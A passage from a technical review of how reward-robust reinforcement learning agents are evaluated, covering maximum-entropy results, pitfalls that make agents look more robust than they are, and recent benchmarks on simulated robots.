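| Different masses | 30 episodes, five seeds | a large entropy weight did at least about as well as two purpose-built robust methods |
| New obstacle in a pushing task | 100 episodes | the maximum-entropy agent often got round it, and the standard agent almost always hit it |
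| Button appears in another place | 10 episodes | the maximum-entropy agent was less sensitive |
| Puck displaced after 20 steps | 100 episodes per distance | only the largest entropy weight withstood large displacements |
| Hole moved in a peg-insertion task | worst position found by a search | at 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did |

These results support using random policies when the physics may change, since an agent that knows several routes can still succeed when one is blocked. They do not show how the agent would perform under a wrong reward. According to the appendix, the experimenters ran the button test by shifting the button's position in the agent's observations, which did not change the dynamics.

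### Faults that make an agent look robust

**The adversary is weaker than the stated set.** This happens if a tester samples rewards at random instead of minimising the return over the set. For example, suppose 400 state-action pairs share a Euclidean error budget, and the tester draws 1,000 random errors that each use the whole budget. The worst of them typically causes only about 16% of the loss that the most damaging error would cause, so the reported worst-case return is far above the closed-form value. If there is no closed form, the tester can detect a weak adversary by giving it more steps or new starting points and checking whether the worst-case return keeps falling.

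*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in a small grid world with a Euclidean set, where the standard adversary wasted a large share of its updates on potential-based shaping. Training against an adversary that avoided shaping gave a clearly higher worst-case return. The paper proves that removing shaping does not change the best achievable worst-case return, so the standard training had stopped short of the best policy. A tester should score both policies with the same adversary or, for this set, with the exact formula for a shared budget.

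**The tester chooses the set's size using the test results.** In Husain and colleagues' experiment, the best entropy weight can be found only by testing on the true reward, which a designer does not have. Choosing the best of several settings also exaggerates its quality. If nine settings are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Typical signs of this problem are a narrow peak at the chosen setting, an advantage that shrinks with new seeds, and a different setting for each task. Liu and colleagues, for example, used correlation levels from 0.3 to 0.9 across five environments. A tester should fix the size in advance or publish the results for all sizes.

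**The rewards have no common scale.** If one candidate reward function is the worst case for every policy, its zero point or units may be the reason. Ratios are also unreliable, because adding a constant to every reward changes them. In the test with listed rewards, Eysenbach and Levine added a constant to each reward function to make its rewards positive, then divided every worst-case reward by the best possible one. A policy that guarantees 0.5 when the best possible guarantee is 1 scores 0.5. If all rewards rise by 10, the same policy scores 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

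Averages over tasks have a similar problem. In the shaping paper, the KL version's average return over eight tasks rises by 39%, but two of the tasks account for more than two-thirds of the gain. Pong, where the score rises from 15.2 to 17.9, hardly affects the average. Scaling each reward by its mean and standard deviation under a reference policy helps, but it magnifies rewards that barely vary under that policy.

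**The tester runs a random policy in greedy form.** In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine noted that many papers on maximum-entropy methods train a random policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. In the ball example, making the policy greedy raises the nominal return by 0.080 and lowers the worst-case return by 0.030, so a tester who reports only the nominal return would see an improvement. In a deterministic environment, identical runs from the same starting state show that the tester has removed the randomness. If the designer deploys the greedy policy, the report should give that policy's worst-case return.

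### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Few recent evaluations vary the reward, and there is no standard test with a stated uncertainty set and an exact worst case. Gu and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers usually tested robust agents in one-off environments, which may favor the method being tested. The benchmark can add normal or uniform noise to the observed rewards, or let an adversary alter them, at every step or at longer intervals. These changes mainly test learning from corrupted rewards. The adversary can be any algorithm, including a language model given the task, the current state and the reward. It is not guaranteed to find the worst case, so scores against different adversaries are not comparable.

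The shaping paper, from November 2026, has the most direct recent tests. It reuses the approach of Husain and colleagues on four simulated walking and running robots, with random bonuses in training that can make backward movement pay. It then measures the true return over 100 episodes and five seeds. The paper reports that its method degrades less than the standard robust method. The entropy version's results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, are less clear:

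| Method | Trained on the true reward | Trained with a reward shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robust training | 2,862 | −260 |
| With shaping removed | 3,386 | −188 |

The new method ended 71 points higher but lost more points, 3,574 compared with 3,121. Neither agent withstood the altered reward, since both ended with a negative return in a task that rewards forward movement.

In a fifth task, Reacher, a robot arm trains with the target in its nominal position and then has to reach it after the experimenters move it to a random position. This changes the reward after training, as a frozen-policy test should. But the standard version of Reacher includes the target's position in the observation, so unless the experimenters removed it, the agent can respond to the move, and its visit frequencies change too. Testing at random positions also measures average performance over possible targets,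 not performance on the worst one.

Other tests have misleading labels. One stress test in Singha suddenly shifts the state by 5 at step 500, but the paper describes it as a test of resilience to noisy feedback. The agent recovered faster than the baseline, which is evidence about its robustness to a sensor or physics fault, not to a wrong reward.
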